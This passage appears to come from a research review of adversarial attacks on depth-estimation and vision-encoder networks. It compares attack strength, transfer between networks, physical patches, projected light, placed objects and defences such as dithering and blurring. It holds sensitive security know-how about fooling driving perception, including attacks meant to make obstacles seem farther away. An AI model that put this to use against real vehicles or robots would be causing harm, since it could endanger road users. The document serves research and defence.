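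Silva and colleagues conclude that attacking attention harms depth estimates more than attacking the final embedding, with reported errors of 1.44 m and 1.07 m respectively. But the plain feature attack in the table did about as well as theirs with 20 steps instead of 250, so their embedding attack may have been weak. The formula for their combined loss is presumably missing a minus sign, because as printed it would pull the attacked embedding towards the clean one.

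No published white-box test appears to compare the small, base and large versions of Depth Anything.

### A better encoder that fared worse

The two base-size encoders in the table differ mainly in pretraining. DINO was pretrained on ImageNet, and DINOv2 on 142 million images with an improved method. DINOv2 gave more accurate depth on clean images, but the depth attack added 2.28 m to its error and 1.18 m to DINO's, leaving DINOv2 less accurate than DINO.

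This comparison is the closest thing to a controlled test of encoder pretraining under a depth attack, and it goes against the idea that scale protects. However, it covers only one pair of networks, which differ in patch size (14 and 16 pixels) and number of training images as well as in training method. Poor features could also explain the result, because a head given poor features tends to predict close to the average depth, and such predictions are harder to change.

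The last row of the table shows results for a DINO encoder that Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet so that its features stayed close to the original ones on clean images and changed little on attacked images. This cut the error under the feature attack from 1.28 m to 0.92 m. The error under the depth attack fell only from 1.79 m to 1.71 m, and the clean error increased. Steadier features are evidently not enough if the attacker knows which features the decoder uses.

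### Errors from 0.6 to 6.4 metres

Two other papers report attacks on depth heads on DINOv2, using the same indoor dataset. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* first appeared in October 2025, and its revised version covers the base and large encoders with the linear head released alongside DINOv2. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked the small encoder. The table compares both papers' results with those of Kowalczuk and colleagues.

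| DINOv2 encoder | Budget | Steps | Loss the attack maximised | Clean RMSE | Attacked RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8/255 | 10 | Mean absolute error | 0.396 | 0.645 |
| Large | 8/255 | 10 | Mean absolute error | 0.373 | 0.588 |
| Small | 8/255 | 20 | Depth training loss | 0.49 | 2.60 |
| Base | 8/255 | 20 | Depth training loss | 0.46 | 2.74 |
| Small | 3/255 | 50 | RMSE | 0.55 | 6.41 |

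Two attacks on the base encoder used the same budget, but one added nine times as much error as the other. The attack with the smallest budget did the most damage. The resulting RMSE of 6.41 m is close to the worst possible, since the dataset's depths end at about 10 m and most indoor surfaces are only a few metres away. Underestimating such short depths can't produce an error that large, so the attack must have pushed the predictions for most of the room towards the far limit.

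Ten extra steps alone would hardly explain a ninefold gap. The heads, losses and step sizes also differ, and nobody has worked out which matters most. The ten-step attack was probably far from the worst case, so its comparison of encoder sizes is hard to use. It added 0.25 m to the base encoder's error and 0.22 m to the large encoder's, and a stronger attack could easily erase or reverse that difference.

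Belousov and colleagues compared small, base and large encoders under their stronger attack, but only on image retrieval, where the encoder has to find photographs of the same building. Retrieval scores fell from between 84% and 89% to about 0.5% for all three sizes. Under the feature attack by Pulfer and colleagues, the giant DINOv2, with 1.1 billion parameters, kept a slightly higher score on the easy queries (7.4%) than the smaller sizes (0.6% to 1.6%), but it still lost over 90% of its original score.

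### What simple defences reveal about the perturbations

The defence in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* makes many copies of the image, each shifted by a few pixels. It computes the encoder's features for every copy, realigns them and averages them. Averaging is meant to preserve the scene's features, which should agree across copies, and partly cancel the effects of the perturbation.

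The defense lowered the base encoder's RMSE under attack from 0.645 to 0.564 m, recovering about a third of the error the attack had added. It lowered the large encoder's from 0.588 to 0.573 m, recovering 7%. The 68% recovery that the paper highlights for depth is for the base encoder and uses a measure that squares the errors, so the method seems to remove the largest mistakes and leave many moderate ones. The paper's classification tests include an attacker who computes gradients through all the shifted copies, but its description of the depth test mentions no such attacker, so the depth errors reported with the defense may be too low.

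Cruder measures worked surprisingly well against the much stronger attack by Belousov and colleagues. Mirroring the attacked image cut the error from 6.41 to 2.12 m, JPEG compression cut it to 1.41 m, and blurring cut it to 0.74 m, though blurring also raised the error on clean images from 0.55 to 0.68 m. The perturbation evidently depends on fine pixel patterns that ordinary image processing destroys. A camera system that compresses or smooths its images before they reach the encoder would be much less vulnerable to this particular attack.

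Their own defence is Floyd–Steinberg dithering, a printing technique that reduces each colour channel to a few levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels. With three levels and a blur afterwards, the error under PGD was 0.71 m. They also tried SIA, an attack that averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image so that the perturbation survives processing. Under SIA, the error was 0.80 m, or 0.79 m when the attacker simulated the dithering.

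That last figure may overstate how well the defence works. The informed attacker imitated the dithering but, as the paper describes it, not the blur, even though a blur is differentiable and easy to include. Knowing about the defence should also help an attacker at least slightly, but here it didn't.

### How much a fine-tuned network inherits

All these tests kept the encoder frozen. In most depth foundation models, the encoder is trained further, which changes the gradients an attacker would need. Pulfer and colleagues tested this on classification by computing perturbations on three public encoders and applying them to versions they had fine-tuned on ImageNet, either in full or with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives accuracy after the feature attack, so higher is safer.

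| Encoder | Not fine-tuned | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

A system built with LoRA inherited nearly all of the pretrained encoder's weakness, while a fully fine-tuned one inherited little of it. Depth Anything starts from DINOv2's weights and then trains on millions of depth maps, which is closer to full fine-tuning. But its first version also has a loss term that keeps its features close to those of the frozen DINOv2, which might preserve some of the weakness. Nobody seems to have tested whether perturbations made on plain DINOv2 fool any version of Depth Anything. Full fine-tuning offers no protection against an attacker who obtains the fine-tuned weights.

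Perturbations rarely transferred between public encoders. Pulfer and colleagues tested 18 encoders and found transfer more likely between different sizes of the same model family, but inconsistent even there. Stronger attack methods transferred better. With a larger perturbation made on the iBOT encoder, a PGD feature attack left DINOv2 with 85.5% classification accuracy, while SIA left it with 39.2%. Silva and colleagues measured transfer only for matching images with captions, where it was weak.

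The evidence that systems inherit an encoder's vulnerabilities is stronger when they keep what the encoder learned. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) reports that perturbations built with public CLIP encoders, which are trained to match images with text, fool a wide range of models built on CLIP.

### One backbone with several outputs in VGGT

VGGT predicts depth maps, 3D points and camera positions from one shared network, so it is a good place to see whether an attack on one output damages the others. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (August 2026) trains a second network to write the perturbations. For a set of predicted points $\hat P$, this generator learns to minimise

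$$\mathcal L_{adv}=\frac{1}{|\hat P|}\sum_{p\in\hat P}\lVert p\rVert_2$$

which makes the whole scene collapse towards the origin. A second term keeps the changes hard to see. Training took about 20 days on one graphics card, but afterwards the generator needs only a single pass of 50 to 500 milliseconds, where an iterative attack takes 25 to 200 seconds per scene.

The paper measures damage by the Chamfer distance, the typical distance from a point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other. On single photographs from the COCO collection, the generator moved the point cloud by 1.57, an ordinary 20-step attack by 1.54, and random noise by 0.53. With 25 views from one of the datasets, the ordinary attack did slightly more damage than the generator (1.93 against 1.91). The generator's advantage is mostly speed, and the ordinary attack's results conflict with the researchers' claim that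 large models such as VGGT resist simple adversarial perturbations.

The generator was trained without a depth loss, but its perturbations still made VGGT's depth maps and camera positions worse. The researchers attribute this to the shared backbone, which is a likely explanation because the separate output heads use the same features. However, they show the effect on depth only in pictures and don't measure the depth error. The perturbations were also fairly large. Their reported signal-to-noise ratio of 29.8 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 8 of 255 colour levels, three times the change in most of Pulfer and colleagues' encoder tests.

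The generator learned from gradients through the whole of VGGT and could have exploited any layer, so the experiment doesn't show that the DINOv2 encoder is the weak part. Applying the same perturbations to Depth Anything, or to DINOv2 with a plain depth head, would help show whether it is.

### Depth Anything 3 and Marigold

No published attack on Depth Anything 3 is known. It would be a natural next target for the VGGT generator because, like VGGT, it accepts several views and predicts geometry with one transformer.

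The same gap exists for Marigold and other depth estimators built from image generators. Marigold compresses the photograph into a small grid of features and uses these features as it removes noise, step by step, from a depth map compressed in the same way. Because that noise is random, the attacker has to average gradients over several draws. With 50 attack steps, 10 draws and 10 denoising passes, this means running the network forwards and backwards 5,000 times, compared with 50 for a network that predicts depth in one pass. Measuring the attack's effect also requires a baseline, because two runs on the same clean photograph already differ.

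Marigold could still be attacked. If a deployed system fixes the random draw, the attacker can fix it too. Versions that predict depth in one step avoid the long chain of passes. Marigold also compresses the photograph only once, before any random noise enters, so an attacker could target the compressed features directly, just as one can attack DINOv2 without its decoder.

The good results of diffusion models as a defence do not carry over to Marigold either. Belousov and colleagues found that passing attacked images through a denoising diffusion model reduced the depth error to 0.79 m, the same as on clean images denoised the same way. But that defence adds noise to the photograph, which masks the perturbation, whereas Marigold adds noise only to the depth map and reads the photograph with the perturbation intact.

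### Broad training against a shared weakness

Large pretrained networks are more accurate in unfamiliar scenes, and users get that benefit whether or not anyone attacks. Sharing an encoder is a disadvantage only under attack, and the disadvantage is greatest when several functions depend on the same features.

Suppose a robot checks its depth map against a separate segmentation of the scene. If an attack fools each network on 10% of images and the failures are independent, both fail on 1%. If they share a frozen encoder, both could fail on nearly 10%. The encoder tests suggest this is a real concern. A single perturbation of the small DINOv2's patch tokens reduced classification from 96.3% to 0.1% and segmentation from 81.4% to 11.6%, while an attack on the segmentation head alone left classification at 40.6%. Adding a network with a different encoder may therefore be safer than adding a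 second task on the same encoder, even if the added network is somewhat less accurate.

The risk outside the laboratory is harder to judge. The DINOv2 and VGGT attacks change pixels across the whole image, which requires access to the camera's data, and Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs fails when the image is resized or flipped. An attacker who can only place objects in the scene would need a patch that disrupts the encoder's features from many distances and angles. No one has yet tested whether one such patch, optimised on public DINOv2 weights, would distort the depth maps of several networks built on those weights.

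## Whether an attack on one depth network works on another

An attacker who cannot obtain a car's depth network can optimise an attack on a public network and hope that it transfers. In published tests, optimised pixel patterns mostly lost their effect on a different network, even one with the same kind of training. Ordinary objects placed in the scene kept much more of their effect, though the way researchers measured the damage probably makes these objects look more effective than they are. Nearly all the tests that name both networks used two self-supervised ones, so it remains unclear whether attacks transfer between self-supervised, supervised and foundation models.

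### Why transfer can work in one direction only

Transfer is a property of a pair of networks. Let $\delta_A$ be an attack optimised on network A and $E_B(\delta_A)$ the damage it does to network B. The transfer rate compares this with the damage from an attack made for B:

$$T_{A\to B}=\frac{E_B(\delta_A)}{E_B(\delta_B)}$$

A rate of 1 means the borrowed attack works as well as a tailored one. If the tailored attack $\delta_B$ is poorly optimised, the denominator is too small and the rate overstates how well the borrowed attack transfers.

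A linear approximation shows why the two directions can differ. Let $g^A_i$ and $g^B_i$ be the derivatives of an object's predicted depth with respect to colour value $i$ in the two networks. The strongest small attack on A moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of $g^A_i$. Its effect on B, divided by that of B's own strongest attack, is

$$T_{A\to B}\approx\frac{\sum_i |g^B_i|\,s_i}{\sum_i |g^B_i|}$$

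where $s_i$ is 1 if the two derivatives have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. The rate in the other direction uses the same $s_i$ but weights them by $|g^A_i|$.

Suppose network A relies on 100 colour values, while network B relies equally on 400, made up of those 100 and 300 others. Suppose also that the signs of their derivatives agree on the shared 100. An attack made on B changes all the values A relies on in the right direction, so its transfer rate is about 1. An attack made on A reliably changes only the shared 100 in the right direction for B. A's derivatives for the other 300 are close to zero and their signs are effectively random, so the effects of those changes on B mostly cancel and the transfer rate is about 100/400, or 0.25.

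The formula can also give a negative rate, which means that an attack designed to increase an object's estimated depth decreases it on the victim network. Studies that report absolute errors cannot show this reversal.

### Small perturbations on similar networks

Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, tested transfer between three networks trained without measured depth: Monodepth, its successor Monodepth2, and PackNet. They wanted each network to predict a chosen depth map $d^t$, such as the original map with every distance 10% larger. Over 500 gradient steps, they adjusted a perturbation $v$ to minimise

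$$\frac{\lVert f(x+v)-d^t\rVert_1}{d^t}$$

with no colour value moving by more than a budget between 0.002 and 0.02. They used 200 KITTI scenes. On Monodepth2 itself, the largest budget brought the predictions to within about 0.5% of all four main targets, which were 5% and 10% closer and farther.

Perturbations did not transfer between PackNet and either Monodepth or Monodepth2, in either direction. PackNet differs from the other two in both its loss and its use of 3D convolutions, so the experiment does not show which difference prevented transfer. Transfer between Monodepth and Monodepth2, which have similar architectures and losses, weakened as the perturbation budget grew. Wong and colleagues suggest that larger perturbations may overfit to the network used to make them.

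The choice of measure could also explain this. The reported error compares the prediction with the target map, not with the clean prediction. If the target is 10% farther away than the clean prediction and the perturbation doesn't affect the victim, the error is 0.1/1.1, or 9%. If the perturbation makes everything look 30% closer, the error is 0.4/1.1, or 36%. A larger budget could therefore do more damage to the victim and still appear to transfer less. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker cannot choose the victim's depth map with this method, but weaker evidence that the victim's depth map stays accurate.

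Wong and colleagues also tried to fool both Monodepth networks with one perturbation. The sum of two perturbations, each optimised for one network, worked almost as well as the originals at the smallest budget but less well at larger ones. Two perturbations that are each within the budget can add up to twice the budget, so this comparison may favour the sum. A single perturbation optimised on both networks at once worked as well as attacking each separately at every budget.

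They conclude that the two networks share a vulnerable space. The joint result is unsurprising at the largest budget, because an attack that could rescale a scene by 30% had room to meet a 10% target on two networks. It is stronger evidence at the smallest budget, where the attack fell about 3 percentage points short of the 10% targets even on a single network.

Both methods need the gradients of every network they fool. Wong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could optimise against a range of likely target networks, but it would take a separate test to show whether this works on a network outside that range.

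### A vehicle patch on three self-supervised networks

To measure how well their 2022 vehicle patch transferred between networks, Cheng and colleagues optimised a version for the back of a black SUV on each of Monodepth2, DepthHints and ManyDepth, then tested every version on all three. The networks were all trained on KITTI video and stereo pairs and took images of the same size.

The table gives the mean depth error in metres, relative to the clean prediction. Bold entries are for attacks tested on the same network they were optimised on. The percentages are transfer rates.

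| Patch optimised on | Effect on Monodepth2 | Effect on DepthHints | Effect on ManyDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | **12.84** | 1.9 (19%) | 0.304 (5%) |
| DepthHints | 9.037 (70%) | **10.027** | 0.524 (9%) |
| ManyDepth | 4.649 (36%) | 1.926 (19%) | **5.876** |

The patch made on DepthHints did 70% as much damage to Monodepth2 as Monodepth2's own patch, but Monodepth2's patch did 19% as much damage to DepthHints as DepthHints' own. Neither patch had much effect on ManyDepth, although ManyDepth's own patch changed its depth estimate by almost 6 m. An attack may therefore not transfer even between networks that share a training signal, dataset and image size.

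Patch position may explain some of the asymmetry. The method optimises the patch's position as well as its pattern, and DepthHints is harder to fool than Monodepth2 when the position is poorly chosen. When Cheng and colleagues fixed the position, Monodepth2 had the larger error in all nine regions of the vehicle. A position that works on DepthHints is therefore likely to work on Monodepth2, but the reverse is less likely. Optimising only the pattern, with the patch in the same place for every network, would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

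Patches transferred much better from DepthHints to Monodepth2 than the other way round, but this is unlikely to be because Monodepth2 reacts more to anything unusual on a car. Some evidence comes from *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which covered whole cars in a driving simulator with repeating textures, an attack called 3D2Fool. A random texture produced an error of 3.07 m on Monodepth2 and 2.83 m on DepthHints, so the two reacted about equally. The error on ManyDepth was only 1.09 m. ManyDepth does seem less sensitive in general, which fits its low errors under borrowed patches.

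The optimised pattern clearly matters on Monodepth2, because a patch with the heaviest camouflage penalty, which looked almost like an ordinary picture, had little effect. A random high-contrast patch would have been a better control, but the mere presence of a sticker is unlikely to explain an error of 9 m.

Changing the network usually weakened the patch more than changing the car. Cheng and colleagues moved patches between the SUV, a sedan and a truck, keeping Monodepth2 as the network. The patches kept 46% to 85% of the effect of a patch made for the new vehicle. In the cross-network test, five of the six rates were 36% or lower.

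The table has no error bars, and its absolute errors do not show whether a patch made for one network shifted the car's estimated depth in the intended direction on another. Direction matters to an attacker who wants to delay braking, and the lens scratches did not reliably shift depth in the same direction on other networks.

### A road marking that does not transfer

The road-marking attack is a useful test because all eight networks in that study depend on the same part of the image. Liu, Wu and colleagues optimised road patches on surrogate networks and applied them to networks that they treated as unknown. They also tried three methods for improving transfer:

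- An ensemble attack optimises one patch against several surrogates.
- Gradient skipping leaves parts of a transformer out of the gradient calculation, so that the patch depends less on details of that network.
- Gradient regularisation reduces extreme gradient values inside the transformer for the same reason.

The table shows the MRSR for each obstacle.

| Obstacle | Basic attack | Ensemble | Gradient skipping | Gradient regularisation |
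|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| Car | −0.023 | −0.014 | −0.018 | −0.023 |
| Roadblock | −0.067 | −0.064 | −0.046 | −0.041 |

All the values for transferred attacks lie between −0.067 and 0.011. When the attacker had full access to the victim network, the smallest value for any network and obstacle was 0.240. If the outputs are proportional to depth, the largest transferred effect would make a roadblock at 12 m appear to be at 11.2 m, whereas the attack is meant to make it appear farther away.

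The ensemble result is also relevant to the suggestion by Wong and colleagues, because optimising against several networks did not produce a patch that fooled others. A larger or more varied set of surrogates might do better.

This failure is consistent with a shared dependence on the road. Liu, Wu and colleagues found the dependence by averaging the absolute values of the gradients, which removes their signs. Two networks can be sensitive to the same patch of road even if brightening it increases one network's estimate of the distance to an obstacle and decreases the other's. The two networks would then have matching weights but different signs in the formula for the transfer rate.

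The experiment gives less information about particular pairs of surrogate and victim. The paper identifies the surrogate only as "e.g., DPT" and does not name the victims. If each value is an average over several victims, shifts in opposite directions could cancel out. Ruling that out would require results for each pair, with absolute as well as signed changes.

The same patches carried over much more easily to other obstacles. On Monodepth2, a patch optimised only for cars had an MRSR of 1.909 on pedestrians and 3.284 on roadblocks. Papers also call this transfer, and Chen, Wang and colleagues use the word for the step from a digital attack to a printed one. The objects they generated kept 76% to 86% of their digital effect on Monodepth2 when printed and placed in a real scene. Neither result is evidence that an attack works on a different network. Chen, Wang and colleagues leave attacks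 without access to the victim network's gradients to future work.

### Black-box attacks that query the victim

A black-box attack can work without transfer if the attacker can submit images to the victim network and see the depth maps it returns. The attacker can then find an attack by trial and error, without gradients. Success shows that hiding the weights does not protect the network, but it is not evidence of transfer, because the attacker optimised the attack on the victim itself.

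In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) used this kind of search to find patterns of coloured light that make an object vanish from the depth map. They projected the patterns onto the object in a model room built at one twelfth of real size. In each round, they projected about 30 candidate patterns, photographed each one and ran the victim network on the photographs. An evolution strategy used the results to choose the next patterns. Testing real projections avoids relying on simulation, which can overstate a pattern's effect. One pattern removed half of a locker in simulation but had much less effect in the real room.

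The attack targeted the small version of Depth Anything V2 and a supervised convolutional network trained on indoor depth measurements. Against Depth Anything V2, the search used 32 patterns per round for up to 1,700 rounds, or up to 54,400 photographs. The final pattern reduced the average difference in predicted depth between the locker and the wall behind it to 31% of its original value. This is clear evidence that an attacker can mislead a foundation model without access to its gradients, at least when the light is bright and visible and the scene stays still.

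Kusakabe and colleagues optimised patterns separately for each network and did not swap them between networks. Swapping them would have tested transfer in both directions between a supervised network and a foundation model.

The other attacks that might seem to succeed in black-box settings do not settle whether attacks transfer either. The term "black-box" in the title of Sun, Shi and colleagues' *Breaking Monocular Depth Estimation with DepthHack* (2025) covers both queries and transfer, so it does not by itself show that an attack made on one network fools another. 3D2Fool is a white-box attack because it uses the depth network's gradient during optimisation. Its errors of 12.75 m on Monodepth2, 10.31 m on DepthHints, 6.78 m on ManyDepth and 2.24 m on the weather-trained RobustDepth show that the method works on several networks, but not that one texture fools all four. Zheng, Lin and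 colleagues leave transfer in black-box settings to future work.

A query-based attack needs thousands of depth maps from the victim network, which a car may never expose to its driver. An attacker who owns the same model of car might extract them and run the queries in private. A transfer attack needs none of the victim's depth maps, but the attacker cannot know in advance whether it will work.

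### Ordinary objects in the scene

The strongest published result for transfer between depth networks comes from an attack that combines both methods. In *π-Jack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) placed objects such as poles, ladders, flags and clumps of grass in driving scenes to disrupt the perspective cues that a network uses, without optimising the objects' colours or textures.

The attack first finds places that matter to the target's predicted depth by erasing parts of the image, filling them in with plausible background and checking how the prediction changes. It keeps the places where someone could reasonably put an object. A particle swarm search then tries different objects, positions and orientations to maximise

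$$\sum_{(u,v)\in T}\bigl|D(u,v)-D'(u,v)\bigr|$$

where $T$ is the target's region in the image, and $D$ and $D'$ are the depth maps before and after the object appears. To find placements that work from a moving car, the search averages this sum over five video frames and five lighting conditions. It uses only the network's output.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues measured a mean depth error of 14.75 m in KITTI scenes with rendered objects, and 10.14 m in a separate test with real objects in 200 scenes. To test transfer, they gave the scenes they had made for Monodepth2 to DepthHints and ManyDepth. The errors fell by only about 2 m and 3 m respectively. Figures from their defence experiment imply errors of 12.82 m and 11.30 m on these networks before any defence, which roughly match those reductions.

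π-Jack can be compared with the vehicle patch because both attacks used Monodepth2 as the surrogate and DepthHints and ManyDepth as the victims. The table shows how much of each attack's effect on Monodepth2 remained on the other two networks. These percentages are not transfer rates, because calculating those would require the error from objects optimised directly on DepthHints or ManyDepth, which π-Jack's paper does not give.

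| Attack made on Monodepth2 | Share left on DepthHints | Share left on ManyDepth |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle patch | 15% | 2% |
| Placed objects | 87% | 77% |

One likely reason is that the object attack has far fewer values to adjust. A patch has thousands of colour values, which the optimiser can fit to one network's particular gradients. For a given object, the π-Jack search controls only position and orientation, with rotations limited to 10 degrees. The lens scratches, which had only four adjustable numbers, also transferred better than most patches. The object attack also does not depend on exact placement, since moving the object up to 3 degrees to either side of its best position still left a median error above 10 m.

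However, π-Jack's measure probably exaggerates both the damage and the transfer. It compares depth maps over the target's original region, and its definition does not exclude pixels that the new object covers. For example, if a ladder 10 m away hides a fifth of a tree 40 m away, the true depth of those pixels changes by 30 m. This adds 6 m to the mean error even if the network estimates every distance correctly. Any other accurate network would show the same 6 m, which would be counted as transfer.

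Occlusion does not explain all of the error. In one example from Zheng, Hu and colleagues, a clump of grass made a distant bush appear much closer without touching it in the image. They do not report how much of the average error comes from covered pixels. Measuring error only on the visible part of the target would separate the network's mistakes from its correct responses to a changed scene.

Their defence experiment has the same ambiguity. They trained Monodepth2 on scenes with adversarial objects, using the view-synthesis method from the earlier hardening study, but the error fell only from 14.75 m to 12.33 m. Training may be less effective against misleading objects than against pixel patterns. But if part of the error comes from the network responding correctly to an object in front of the target, no training should remove that part.

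The attacker also has less control than with a patch, because the search maximises the absolute change and the target may therefore appear either closer or farther away. In one real scene, a traffic sign hid the base of a tree and made the tree look more distant, while a ladder made another tree look closer. An attack that makes a distant tree look near could cause sudden braking, but it would not help someone who wants a car to overlook an obstacle.

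### Pairs across the three kinds of network

An attack can be built on one network (the surrogate) and tested on another (the victim). Each can be self-supervised, supervised or a foundation model, which gives nine combinations, and in six of them the surrogate and victim are of different kinds. The studies by Wong and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Zheng, Hu and colleagues all used self-supervised networks as both surrogate and victim. So did the tests that exchanged attacks between hardened versions of Monodepth2, and the lens-scratch tests, except where the scratches were optimised on an object detector.

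Except possibly for the road-marking study, none of these studies tests whether an attack made on one kind of network (self-supervised, supervised or foundation model) works on another kind. Other published work may include such tests. The road-marking study's eight networks include all three kinds, but without the names of the networks its attacks were tested on, its results cannot be matched to any particular pairing.

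Results for transfer between self-supervised networks are a poor guide to the missing combinations. Attacks might transfer even less between networks that also differ in training signal and architecture, but a close relationship is not always necessary, since scratches made to attack an object detector also worked on a depth network. Foundation models that share a frozen encoder are a special case, because an attacker can target the encoder itself.

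A first test could use Monodepth2, AdaBins and a version of Depth Anything that predicts depth in metres, all on the same KITTI scenes. Researchers would optimise a patch on each network, in the same position, and apply it to the other two, which covers all six transfers between kinds of network. They should report signed and absolute changes in predicted depth, along with each target network's response to its own patch and to a random patch of similar contrast. Adding a second network of each kind would show whether transfer is weaker between kinds than within them. Repeating the test with placed objects, and measuring only the pixels they leave uncovered, would show whether their advantage over patches is real.
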